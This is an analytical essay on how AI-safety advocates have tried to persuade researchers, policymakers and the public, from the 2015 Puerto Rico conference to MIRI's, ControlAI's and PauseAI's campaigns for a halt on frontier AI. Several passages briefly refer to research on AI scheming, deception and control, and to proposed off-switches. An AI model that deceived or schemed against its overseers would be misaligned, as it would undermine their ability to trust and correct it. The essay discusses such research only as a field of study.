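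The Future of Life Institute soon tried something closer to Karnofsky's plan. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and experts in economics, law and ethics. The organizing committee included DeepMind's three founders, Stuart Russell, and research leaders from Google and Microsoft. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no journalists were present, and nobody could share another participant's remarks without permission. Most of the programme was about jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. Yudkowsky and Shane Legg of DeepMind were on a panel in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

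In *2015*, the institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that by its end essentially all of the 80 or so participants had signed an open letter calling for safety research. Thousands of others signed later. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists DeepMind's founders, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, and Tom Dietterich, the president of the main scientific society for AI, among the first 70 or more signatories.

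The signatures are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Signers endorsed research to make AI "robust and beneficial", a goal few engineers would oppose. The guests were also not typical of their field. Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and Steinhardt were there, and two of the AI researchers on the committee had already led a study of AI's long-term future for Dietterich's society. The letter did show other researchers that respected colleagues thought the subject legitimate, which matters to a doctoral student choosing a thesis topic.

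Money probably did more. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for a research programme, and nearly 300 applicants competed for the first grants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought promising proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Together, the two donors gave about $7 million to 37 projects. Open Philanthropy regarded these as the first grants explicitly aimed at supporting mainstream academic work on AI risk. Three projects studied how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, and one, at MIRI, concerned superintelligent systems. Others dealt with the economic effects of AI or with human control of weapons, which are important but have less to do with AI risk.

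Unlike a signature, a grant commits a researcher to months of work, though they may have already planned to do it. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have been funded elsewhere. It also found that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was somewhat under-represented. Some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, perhaps because the budgets were small for the length of the application. The grants may therefore have had the least effect on deep learning, which was about to become the most important part of the field.

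Two years later, Open Philanthropy reported the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grant-holders had organized or attended. It believed the programme had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they could do about safety, but was unsure how large the effect was. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still publishes its verdict that taking part was worthwhile, although its own money probably added little to these wider benefits.

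Papers and workshops show that people were active, but they don't show what those people would have done without the grants. Comparing the winners with the unsuccessful applicants would be a better test, because more than 200 of those applicants had also said they wanted to work on AI safety. If those who narrowly missed a grant published as much about safety as the winners, the programme mostly identified people who were already interested, whereas if they returned to their old subjects, the money changed what people worked on.

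### Collaboration among governments and laboratories

More recent collaborations have been larger and more official. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) grew out of a conference that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society. Its editors drew on existing research plans, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, and revised the text over several rounds of comments until it reflected broad agreement.

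A document made this way can help a funding agency decide what to support and help a government identify work that rivals are willing to do together. It is unlikely to change what its contributors work on, since many of them could find their own plans in it. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came from the Shanghai AI Lab, the EU AI Office, India's information technology ministry, and the British, Japanese and Korean institutes for AI safety or security. Hardly any of these bodies existed in 2013, and MIRI's workshops could not have reached similar organizations at the time.

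The *International AI Safety Report* reviews existing research instead of setting priorities. World leaders asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to Bengio and colleagues, a team of more than 30 wrote the 2026 edition and had full discretion over the text. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then government nominees, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups reviewed a combined draft. The nominees gave only technical advice, and the report recommends no particular policy. These rules let people who disagree about AI risk work on the same document, but they also mean that readers can infer little about what contributors believe from their names on it. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

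The list of contributors suggests that the group has widened since the Puerto Rico conference. At least five people from the conference are on it, including Russell and Dietterich, both as senior advisers. But it also includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology. Kapoor helped write the report, so at least one prominent skeptic has spent time working through the evidence with people who fear the worst outcomes from AI. The list doesn't show whether this changed his research or theirs.

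## The case for persuading skeptical AI researchers directly

Direct persuasion aims to convince skeptical researchers that AI is dangerous. Its advocates would present the case for AI risk and answer objections until the researchers either accept the argument or show what is wrong with it. Other kinds of outreach may not change what researchers believe, since someone can sign an open letter, take a safety grant or help write an international report without being convinced.

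### Why start with researchers

Researchers build AI systems, and most of them learned to do so at a university, so a professor who takes AI risk seriously may influence what companies build without ever working for one. Professors also review papers, help award grants and decide which theses their students may write. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, was a doctoral student when he described his attempts to interest academics in the subject in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). He argued that it matters whether academics find safety research reasonable, even if they never do any, because they have this power over people who might.

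Academics also work with governments. According to its *Academic engagement*, the British government's AI Security Institute has worked with Sergey Levine of Berkeley on reducing deception in large models, and with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon on making models unlearn things.

The main reason to persuade researchers directly is that ministers and journalists, who can't easily check the argument themselves, ask them whether the danger is real. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) describes watching all four of the White House's AI symposia that summer and noticing how often researchers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. An official in the audience would have had good reason to drop the subject of long-term risk. A public campaign may win over many people and still fail if the experts keep giving that answer. Researchers are also the people most likely to find any serious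 mistake in the argument for AI risk.

But persuaded researchers do not necessarily stop building. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at the leading companies said they discussed it regularly, with their superiors' encouragement, while the same companies raced to automate AI research. The academics were more skeptical. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Persuasion is therefore most needed in universities, where it would mainly affect what researchers teach and tell others. It has done less than one might hope in the companies, where many people already accept the danger.

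### The 2014 exchange

In a January 2014 conversation (Steinhardt and Muehlhauser 2014), Muehlhauser blamed inferential distance for his lack of success with AI researchers, who had never studied the future of AI. Steinhardt put more weight on cultural distance and thought many of them had a decent reason for not studying it.

The two differed most clearly over forecasts. When a researcher said that nobody could put a probability on human-level AI, Muehlhauser would reply that they already relied on such predictions, for instance by saving for retirement because they thought AI was unlikely to overturn the economy within 15 years. The researcher would grant the point and still decline to give a number. Steinhardt thought this was reasonable because even the best forecasters have a poor record over long periods. He preferred to identify the next problem and work on it. Muehlhauser objected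 that someone who expects human-level AI in more than 150 years should perhaps work on biosecurity instead. Steinhardt conceded that dates should affect which subfield a person enters, though not which problem they choose within it, and Muehlhauser pointed out that most academics do have to choose a subfield.

Muehlhauser's stories show that researchers were unfamiliar with the argument, and Field's 2025 survey suggests that many still are, but the stories don't show that unfamiliarity was the main obstacle. Muehlhauser himself says the researchers did not want to spend time on a subject that would not affect their lives in the next five years. A longer explanation would not help if they were unwilling to listen to it. Steinhardt's advice about how to begin is therefore worth taking even if Muehlhauser was right about what the listeners lacked.

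Another possibility, which Muehlhauser seems to have underrated, is that some researchers understood MIRI well enough and disagreed. MIRI worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Steinhardt said he didn't know how to convince AI researchers of its relevance, because he didn't think it was likely to be relevant. A speaker who attributes every refusal to some kind of distance will miss such disagreement.

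Steinhardt would have pointed to the harm that badly engineered systems can do, then named a "next core difficulty", a specific problem the listener could start on, rather than arguing that a whole area matters in the long run. His own candidate was formal specification. Researchers who analyse programs were already fairly good at proving that a program satisfies a precise requirement, but writing a requirement that captures what people want is much harder. An engineer might prove, for example, that a car's software always applies the brakes within a tenth of a second of a signal, but nobody has a formula for driving considerately. Steinhardt thought these researchers would be very happy to see progress on this, especially if someone found a good way to measure it, because people tend to work on what they can evaluate.

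He would also have left out the contested premises. One of the first things he had seen on MIRI's website was the orthogonality thesis, which he disagreed with. He also wasn't sure that anyone needed to prove systems safe. He still thought the problem was really important, so at least one capable researcher could care about AI safety without accepting MIRI's whole argument.

Steinhardt also objected to Yudkowsky's prose. Muehlhauser tried to make his own writing easy to skim, so that readers could jump to a point they might dispute, whereas Yudkowsky wanted readers to feel a conclusion "in their bones". Steinhardt would not call Yudkowsky's approach clarity, and thought his essays were better at evangelizing. This had attracted many people to LessWrong but was not necessarily what skeptical readers wanted.

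Muehlhauser liked much of this, and had once drafted a similar case called "Trustworthy autonomous programs". But some people feared such a case would lead researchers to do work that was "barely valuable at all", and he doubted it would draw anyone to the problems Yudkowsky considered useful. He had seen at the 2013 workshops how easily people with a different motive drift away from those problems. He also thought a self-improving AI posed a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because engineers can test the car, turn it off, adjust it and test it again.

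Steinhardt preferred to imagine a continuous scale running from today's systems to those of a few decades ahead, with researchers working their way up. Muehlhauser could picture one way for this to succeed. Programmers had already proved the correctness of seL4, the small core of an operating system, and in a couple of decades they might do the same for the part of an AI that makes its decisions, leaving its vision and movement to ordinary software. But Steinhardt admitted that work at the hard end of the scale might be entirely different in character, and Muehlhauser expected that this would be common. They agreed that the milder framing recruits people to useful work only if lessons from today's systems carry over to much more capable ones, which neither could show.

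### What the milder framing produced

Steinhardt, Amodei and Christiano were among the researchers who put this advice into practice in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discussed accidents in machine learning systems and listed five practical research problems. One was how to avoid side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because this lets it finish sooner. Olah wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that earlier discussion had mostly been hypothetical and speculative, and that it was essential to ground the concerns in real machine learning research. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021), a later list to which Steinhardt also contributed, described four problems as "ready for research".

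Safety has since become a substantial academic subject. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The largest topic, with about 35% of the safety papers, was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Steinhardt had told Muehlhauser that it would be good to push on tools for this. But safety's share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, soon after the release of ChatGPT, so more impressive AI probably did more to bring researchers in than any way of presenting the problem.

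Silva's count also gives some support to Muehlhauser's worry. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 28 were mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems, ways of controlling them, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Another 37 concerned the foundations of agency, the kind of theory MIRI favoured. (Silva's own complaint is that safety research neglects racism, and none of the 2,182 abstracts names Black communities.) But the 28 papers are a low estimate of the work that bears on catastrophe, because Silva separately counted 398 papers on alignment training and 113 on scalable oversight, which is the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check. Research that explains part of today's chatbot may also help someone detect deception in a later one, if the findings carry over.

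Steinhardt's own view had changed by 2022, when he wrote *More Is Different for AI*. He contrasted engineers, who start from the faults of existing systems, with philosophers, who reason about very advanced ones. He had begun mostly on the engineers' side but now thought that machine learning researchers significantly underrated philosophy. He argued that AI systems had repeatedly changed in kind as they grew, so some important failures might be absent from every current system and then appear too quickly for a wait-and-see approach. This concedes a good deal to Muehlhauser. But Steinhardt also thought that philosophers underrated how much well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal about future ones. If he is right on both points, advocates can begin with present-day faults but should also discuss failures that current systems don't show.

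### Hobbhahn's hundred academics

Hobbhahn tried an approach close to Steinhardt's with 100 to 200 academics, most of them doctoral students. That count includes people he reached through short chats and invited talks. At two events for young researchers, he stood beside a poster that invited questions about AI safety. Most people were more open than he had expected, though most of the arguments about unintended harm were new to them. They found it much easier to imagine a government using AI for surveillance than an AI system doing something its makers had not intended.

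His main advice was to explain rather than convince. At first he tried to persuade people that AI safety mattered a lot and that they should consider working on it. Most of these conversations felt like failures, because few people change their lives after one conversation. Assuming he was right also made him less willing to listen to criticism, and he wrote that someone who is trying hard to convince you can seem untrustworthy. He did better when he explained why some people worry about AI and let his listeners draw their own conclusions.

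When Hobbhahn opened conversations by talking about extinction, listeners who could not see how AI might cause it suspected that he wanted attention or did not do serious research. They were more interested in technical problems, such as the difficulty of explaining why a neural network gives a particular answer. One reader objected that people who never hear about extinction will continue to misunderstand the purpose of AI safety. Hobbhahn replied that he would only avoid starting with it, and that many of his conversations reached the subject after half an hour.

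He learned from the academics too, who had already published a great deal on robustness and interpretability, including some of exactly what he needed. He concluded that people in AI safety sometimes reinvent existing work. He also found that academics took papers seriously, even ones that had not been peer reviewed, but tended to dismiss blog posts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was one of the papers he found most useful to send them.

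Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed their research. They needed publications and feared that other academics would not take safety work seriously. Hobbhahn therefore suggested topics near their own. For example, someone who trained agents with rewards could study how to design the rewards. Some preferred to describe their existing work as safety research, which he admitted having done himself. Muehlhauser had feared that the milder framing would draw people into work of little value, and some of these people did not have to change their work at all.

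The professors and postdoctoral researchers were the most dismissive, though Hobbhahn had met only a handful. They had watched earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing, and their standing depended on their current field. This is a problem for the case for persuading researchers, since ministers and journalists are most likely to consult senior academics.

All this is one person's impression. The conversations had become easier over about three years, but Hobbhahn could not tell how much this was because of a better pitch, his rising status or better AI. About a year after the post, he added that he had since talked to few academics and to more lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, who seemed much more receptive. Probably fewer than one in ten of them spread the message or changed what they did, but that was more than he had expected. ChatGPT had come out in the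 meantime, so this is not a fair comparison of the two audiences.

### MIRI's interviews

Another way to reach experts is to interview them. In the second half of 2013, MIRI published 16 interviews with specialists, on subjects from secure software to philosophy. Each took only a few hours of staff time, compared with 5 to 25 hours for a short analytical blog post and 10 to 60 for an in-depth one. The interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had about 13,500 unique page views, close to the 15,500 for MIRI's most-read analysis that year.

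In an interview, the expert does most of the explaining, so they needn't feel that MIRI is selling them something. MIRI also used the interviews to test its assumptions. For example, Greg Morrisett, a specialist in secure software, completely agreed with a post arguing that mathematical proofs make a system safer but don't guarantee that it is safe. MIRI counted this as weak confirmation, which seems right, since few people in his field would dispute the claim.

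Muehlhauser hoped to turn such conversations into a cycle. MIRI would talk to intelligent critics who resembled the people it wanted to influence, then write whatever best addressed their objections. If the critics still objected after reading it, MIRI would ask why, and might discover a flaw in its own reasoning. Otherwise, it would ask what other objections they had. This is a sensible response to inferential distance, because it shows which steps a listener is missing. It would also identify people like Steinhardt, who knew some of the steps and rejected them.

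MIRI had no measure of what the interviews achieved, beyond Muehlhauser's impression that many had started useful relationships. He also noticed that many graduate students, but not professors, were asking MIRI for research topics, and that some of the students' advisers would have welcomed ready-made proposals. MIRI planned to publish some, which would have given students the sort of definite problem that Steinhardt recommended.

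### The separation from universities

While most academics ignored the subject, people worried about AI risk built their own institutions, with their own training programmes, funders and websites. In December 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argued that they had escaped the slowness of universities but had also lost some of the scrutiny and public trust that universities provide. (Transformer, a publication about AI and politics, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest donors.)

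There are some signs that scrutiny has suffered. Language-processing researchers complained to one another that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering published methods. Another group warned that research on AI scheming could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago and were too ready to see what they hoped to see. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a study that found the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. The paper proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

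The field may also have lost talent because of the separation. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, so the field has no shortage of beginners. Experienced supervisors are scarcer, and universities have many. Some academics doubt that they would be welcome. A commenter on *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* who knew many psychologists and biologists said that the brighter ones became excited when they heard that AI should share human values, which many of them study. When they asked whether people in AI safety would respect their expertise, he had to answer "Probably not". An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise suspected the AI safety community of some prejudice against traditional academia.

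Academic and company researchers in AI safety are not completely separate. *What holds AI safety together?* reports that they form distinct clusters in the co-authorship network of 200 safety papers, but that over 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. This is weak evidence of collaboration between the groups, because a single shared co-author is enough to connect two clusters. Publishing at the same conferences does not guarantee scrutiny from people with different concerns either. Among 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that about 83% of collaborations were within one of the two fields.

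Many people in AI safety reply that universities are the wrong target. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a 2022 forum post, called for safety to become a respected academic field, and several commenters disagreed. One argued that academics have to publish, so they study current systems and choose subproblems they can finish quickly, while the field needs a few people with a very deep understanding of alignment. Another suspected that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety would let its staff carry on as before and mention "AGI safety" in its press releases. Publishing is also slow. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

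Academics also lack computing power. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and a typical academic AI researcher surveyed that year could use about four GPUs, the chips that train AI models, at a time. Transformer put the number needed to train a leading model in 2025 at more than 100,000, at least 25,000 times as many. Government funding is unlikely to close the gap soon. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that when the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. *After the Award* (2026) lists several programmes through which Anthropic and OpenAI give academics some access to finished models, but using a model is very different from inspecting how a company trained it.

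These are good reasons for some researchers to work at a company or nonprofit, but much weaker reasons not to try persuading professors. A professor with four GPUs can still teach a course, review a paper and answer a minister's questions. Professors may also be freer than company researchers to publish unfavorable findings. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through research papers for unflattering implications.

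The shortage of time is a harder objection to answer. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 because someone explained AI risk well may not finish until around 2031. Anyone who expects AI to surpass people before then cannot rely much on the next generation and has to persuade researchers who already have some standing. In Hobbhahn's experience, these researchers were the hardest academics to persuade.

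## The case for addressing the public and policymakers

A government can stop a company from training an AI system even if nobody at the company thinks the system is dangerous. Anyone who thinks there is too little time to win over skeptical AI researchers therefore has a strong reason to address governments and the voters who elect them. MIRI came to this view in 2023, after two decades spent mostly on research and outreach to technical people.

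### MIRI's argument

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy. Its aim was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, all over the world. Together with the change of direction that MIRI had announced that January, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If anyone builds AI that is smarter than people using present methods, it will probably kill everyone.
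2. Alignment research will probably not solve this problem before someone builds such an AI.
3. Development must therefore stop everywhere until people know how to do it safely.
4. Only governments acting together can stop it.
5. They will do so only if policymakers understand the danger, so advocates must state it plainly.

The second step is based partly on MIRI's experience and partly on forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed, and it thought most other alignment researchers were avoiding the hardest problems. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put human-level AI nine years away. The forecasts matter more, because one institute's failure is weak evidence about what a much larger field will achieve, especially since MIRI's methods were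 unusual.

MIRI wants the halt to be temporary, and thinks it would be tragic if people never built such systems. It wants an international agreement because a company or country that stops alone leaves the work to its competitors. Its governance researchers have published a draft agreement, according to MIRI (2025), and its chief executive has testified to Canada's House of Commons.

MIRI conceded that political efforts were very unlikely to succeed. It chose them because every other plan looked worse, and because officials and the public had reacted to the warnings of 2023 more sensibly than it had expected. At a Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

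This argument requires only that governments be a better bet than research, even if neither is likely to succeed. But a comparison between two small chances is easy to get wrong. If someone thinks research has a 2% chance of success and a treaty has 4%, being slightly too pessimistic about research or too optimistic about a treaty could lead them to the wrong choice. One person at MIRI favored research in a dissent published with the January announcement. They thought it was still MIRI's comparative advantage, and expected more over the next one to three years from influencing company decision-makers and building an academic consensus than from regulation. Nearly three years later, Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models, so the dissenter was right at least about the pace of regulation.

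### Why MIRI will not soften the message

Legislators usually trade concessions, and MIRI fears that this would weaken a serious law until it was useless. It believes policymakers will pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

If MIRI is right about the danger, a treaty that exempts one large developer from a halt may prevent nothing, so there is less room for compromise than with a pollution tax, where a smaller tax still prevents some pollution. This helps explain the rules that a former English teacher on MIRI's staff set out in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. The staff do not haggle, so their call for a halt that might last decades is not an opening bid. They avoid arguments they know to be weak and try to sound exactly as alarmed as they think the situation warrants.

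MIRI also has a more practical reason. It says that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but water down their views in public, which leaves room for someone to be candid. It accepts that officials may ignore it or stop inviting it for a while. MIRI is willing to risk its respectability but not its credibility. Staying credible is slow work, and MIRI admits in the same post that it had published disappointingly little in the previous six months.

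MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff. Since many of them cannot check the argument themselves, MIRI also wants to reach their advisers, particularly those with experience in national security, and the general public, whom elected officials want to please. It would like to persuade AI experts too, but doesn't expect to win over a large majority of them and doesn't think it has to. The case for persuading researchers, by contrast, assumes that a minister will ask a professor and drop the subject if the professor is dismissive. MIRI is betting that enough advisers can judge a risk for themselves. It still seeks out technical critics, because only they can hold its arguments to a high standard.

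The phrase "if and only if" is too strong. MIRI says that elected officials respond to their constituents, so an official might vote for a halt without understanding it. Understanding may also not be enough. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the campaign group PauseAI's position at a conference it held at the parliament in February 2026, but said she needed more public support.

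The best evidence for speaking plainly comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs legislators. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls showing a draft statement to British MPs and their staff, who all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement. But it attributes the warning to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads, and it asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which the government had already promised. ControlAI's experience therefore supports being frank about the danger, but it is much weaker evidence that legislators will accept a demand as large as MIRI's.

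### Three researchers for every advocate

García Martínez also endorses a separate argument for advocacy from "We're Not Advertising Enough", the third in a series of seven forum posts on AI governance by a Washington advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In May 2025, Mass_Driver estimated that 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates were working on AI governance in the United States, about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Mass_Driver thinks advocates should outnumber researchers.

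Governance research mostly helps by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are to use it. If a thousand people are building houses, it makes sense for one of them to work as a full-time surveyor, but if there are only two, both should build. Much governance research helps even less directly than a surveyor does. For example, a paper that classifies types of policy may help someone criticise a proposal, which may help someone else draft a bill, which an advocate must then take to a legislator.

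A formula that is not in the series makes the argument precise. Let *A* be the number of advocates and *R* the number of researchers, and suppose that their total influence is *A* × *R*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *b* measures how much research helps. The next advocate adds *R*<sup>*b*</sup>, and the next researcher adds about *b* × *A* × *R*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, so the advocate adds more whenever *R*/*A* is greater than *b*. With 3.6 researchers per advocate, the next researcher would add more only if doubling research made every advocate at least 12 times as effective, which is not believable.

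The conclusion would therefore hold even if the count were far off, and the count is rough. The author read organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages, sorted people by job title, and made self-described snap judgments about who worked on AI governance. The author counted policy analysts as researchers and communications directors as advocates, and left out government employees, most professors and people who wanted no coordination among AI companies. To protect privacy, the author did not publish the list, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

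The author excluded 22 people at the research group Epoch AI and 64 at three institutes based in Britain, which lowered the ratio. The author also left out the ten staff of their own organisation, who were about to lose their funding. This raised the ratio, but counting all ten as advocates would only reduce it to 3.1. Allowing for researchers who do some advocacy themselves brings it to about 180 to 65.

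The assumption that research works only through advocates is easier to question, because officials and company staff can read a paper without an advocate's help. One reader brought up *AI 2027*, a detailed, heavily researched scenario of how AI might develop, which reached the US vice president. The author replied that it was really advocacy, with the research on a secondary page for anyone still interested. That description is reasonable, but *AI 2027* would have been poor advocacy without the research.

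The formula also treats people as interchangeable, whereas the author says the best advocates tend to be extroverts and few researchers are. A researcher who would be only a tenth as good at advocacy as the average advocate should switch only if *b* is below 0.36, meaning that doubling the research would make advocates less than 28% more effective. This could easily be true or false. The ratio is a good reason for funders to hire more advocates and for sociable researchers to consider advocacy, but it isn't enough to show that a particular researcher should change jobs.

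Some of the advocates' work is basic and requires no new research, such as correcting misunderstandings about current law. In December 2024 the author met with at least five congressional offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

### Other campaigns, other aims

ControlAI wants much the same thing as MIRI, an international prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It tries to meet everyone involved in making laws, explain the risk and ask them to act on it. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. It asks lawmakers to take a public position so that their colleagues will know they are worried. According to García Martínez, the first ten or so supporters in Britain were the hardest to get, and after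 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to others.

PauseAI is trying to build a mass movement to demand a treaty pausing the development of advanced general-purpose AI. It thinks briefing politicians isn't enough without public pressure. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe a legislator who believes everything in an excellent briefing but does nothing, because none of her constituents has ever written to her about AI. They compare her to someone choosing a restaurant for a date, who would take all the blame for a bad meal at an empty restaurant but share it with the crowd at a busy one. They argue that a visible movement makes it safer for politicians to say what they already think.

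They admit that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong movement behind it, but argue that a treaty on AI needs more pressure because companies and governments have far more to gain from AI. This is plausible, but it means that the movement must be unusually strong. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years, and its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. PauseAI UK says that half of them came with another group, Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harms AI is already causing.

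The British chapter is more flexible than its name suggests. It supports a law that would make developers liable for harm, which it considers the most useful legislation Britain could realistically pass soon, and it leaves the wording of treaties to groups such as MIRI. It also likes that its name states its main demand, because this makes the demand harder to weaken.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico conference for researchers in 2015, now addresses a much wider public. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation, according to the press list on the institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*, and it has since run advertisements across the United States. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of a meeting the institute held in New Orleans. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser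 Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who worked for Democratic presidents. The declaration would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. It also covers jobs, childhood, faith and civil liberties.

MIRI wants policymakers to understand one fact, whereas the declaration lets people support the same prohibition for different reasons. A trade unionist and a pastor can both sign it without having heard of instrumental convergence. This makes the coalition larger, but it may also make it less reliable, because some members might reasonably feel they had achieved their goals if Congress passed a good law on jobs and children.

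Humans in Control, which the researcher Vael Gates founded in January 2026, has a similar mix of concerns and a more definite timetable. It recruits volunteers in early presidential primary states to question candidates in person while the candidates are still forming their views. It hopes that whoever wins in 2028 will take executive action on AI early in 2029, and says grassroots pressure will not be enough without policy work and diplomacy.

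### Briefing legislators and organising voters

These groups all do advocacy, but briefing a legislator and building a movement are very different jobs. García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings in Britain and compares the skill to tennis, which nobody learns from a book. She had to notice when someone's attention drifted, answer unexpected objections and admit when a question was outside her expertise. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could do about the problem, and she now suggests a next step early in the conversation. A legislator's background, such as having studied computer science or having a child who works in technology, usually mattered more than their party, though she had expected the parties to differ a lot.

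An organiser has to recruit people who will recruit others. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in knowing other participants and having organised before. PauseAI therefore trains volunteers to lead local groups and to train others. It doesn't worry much if their letters to politicians are clumsy, because politicians mostly notice how many people wrote and how much trouble they took. Humans in Control recognised that organising is a distinct skill when it replaced its founder in August with Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org and had far more experience of running a grassroots organisation.

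Briefings seem to be the cheaper way to get signatures. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*, a comparison written with a colleague, reports that 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026. About three staff did most of the work, and nearly half of the undecided politicians they met went on to sign. ControlAI's supporters in Britain had also sent more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced only about five to ten of the signatures. (The two writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they say so.)

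However, collecting signatures is still far from passing a law. The same comparison includes the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign that got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Britain passed the world's first binding national climate law three and a half years after the campaign began. The Big Ask had over 100 staff and a coalition of more than 100 charities, and most people already knew about its subject. ControlAI is also reaching mainly backbenchers. During the same 16 months, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with companies and others who favour it, and about one with ControlAI.

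### Coalitions and the size of the demand

Several people told MIRI's communications manager that this was not how politics works. They advised her to be diplomatic, build credibility and stay within the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. She replied that plenty of groups were already doing that. This is a good point about marginal value, since even someone who thinks gradual coalition-building is usually better can see the use of having one group do something else.

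The reply weakens as more people speak candidly. In its donor update at the end of 2024, MIRI could still say that few scientists were explaining the situation frankly to policymakers or the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and dozens of members of Congress were soon promoting new proposals. MIRI had already begun to adapt. For 2026, it expected to write less new material and help others use its existing work to warn their own audiences (MIRI, 2025).

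The gradual approach has also become more promising since the November 2026 midterms. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a strong AI bill might get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but that overriding a presidential veto, which takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House, would be very hard. He suggests starting with measures both parties like, such as requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft. He also sees some signs of support for "kill switches", which would let companies shut down dangerous systems. These resemble a smaller request in MIRI's strategy, that governments and companies build an "off-switch" so they can halt development later if they decide to, so incrementalists and MIRI's staff could support much the same first bill.

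García Martínez advises deciding beforehand what can be traded away. For example, someone who wants a price on carbon can accept either a tax or tradable permits if both would work. This allows more compromise than MIRI's rules seem to, but the two approaches are compatible, since MIRI could concede almost any detail of how a halt works and still insist on a halt.

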